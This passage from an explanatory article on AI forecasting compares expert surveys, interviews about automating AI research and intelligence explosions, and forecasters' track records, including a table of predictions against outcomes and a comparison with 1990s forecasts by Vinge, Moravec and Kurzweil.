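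AI Impacts also struggled to reach the people closest to the newest systems. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. Frontier companies now publish less in such places, so their researchers were probably under-represented. Those researchers know more about the technology but often have a financial interest in its success, so their answers would not necessarily be better.

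Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) compared the two groups more closely in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewing 25 researchers in August and September 2025. All but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research.

The 23 researchers did not necessarily predict an intelligence explosion. In 16 of the interviews, researchers expressed doubts about explosive growth, for reasons such as limited computing power and data. Field and colleagues also defined an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining exponential growth, which is a weaker claim than runaway growth. Many more people might have agreed that such an explosion was possible than that it was likely.

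Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Social pressure may explain some of this difference. A PhD student said academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while company researchers said their leaders encouraged such discussions. Some participants also pointed out that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to join these companies, and that the companies have to impress investors.

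The sample was small, and the participants were probably more interested in the subject than most researchers are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found seven of the participants through papers on topics such as self-improvement and reached ten through recommendations and personal contacts.

In the 2023 edition of the much larger AI Impacts survey, slightly more than half of respondents gave about even odds or better to a similar argument that AI doing nearly all research could, within five years, make technological progress more than ten times as fast.

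People outside AI companies are also concerned about an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) was written by a group that includes the university researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

### How good are these forecasters?

Experts have recently underestimated AI much more often than they have overestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer who sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, compared many predictions with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had done somewhat better.

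| Prediction | Middle forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026 |

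The mathematical result still needs formal confirmation, which could take years. But other forecasting errors were also large. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030 on a test of hard programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

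These mistakes are a good reason to suspect that the panel's 2050 date is too late, but they don't justify any particular earlier date. Most of the predictions were about tests or sales, whereas the panel's definition of AGI requires it to do most office work. Forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic growth by now have been right. They may have underestimated both how quickly AI would learn to pass tests and how much more it would need to learn before it could replace people.

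Todd found that the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Developments they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. The *AI 2027* scenario has also done well. Its authors estimated in August that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed it described, and Anthropic's revenue was well above what it projected for the largest AI company. But the scenario also predicted that China would combine its AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened.

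A good record over 18 months doesn't show whether progress will run away, because forecasters could do well in that period by assuming a fast trend would continue. Forecasts with short timelines will come true only if the trend becomes much faster.

### Compared with the 1990s

The best-known forecasts of the 1990s ranged from Vinge's 2005 to about 2050, a span of 45 years. Current median forecasts for AI that can replace researchers or match people at all tasks range from 2027 to 2050, a span of 23 years. The range has narrowed only because the early dates have passed. Moravec's forecast, at the late end, implied full human ability by about 2048, only two years before the current panel's date for AGI.

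AI researchers as a group, however, now expect human-level AI much sooner than they used to. AI Impacts surveys found a median date of 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in about eight years.

Kurzweil has kept his dates while other forecasts have changed. He expects human-level AI in 2029, which is now later than Lifland and colleagues' forecast for a superhuman researcher but much earlier than the forecasts in the two expert surveys. The bigger disagreement is about how quickly AI advances after that. Kurzweil allows 16 years between human-level AI and the singularity, while the forecast in the newsletter thezvi is that a superhuman researcher will quickly lead to superintelligence. In the 1990s, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil disagreed about the same interval, which Yudkowsky thought might last only an hour.
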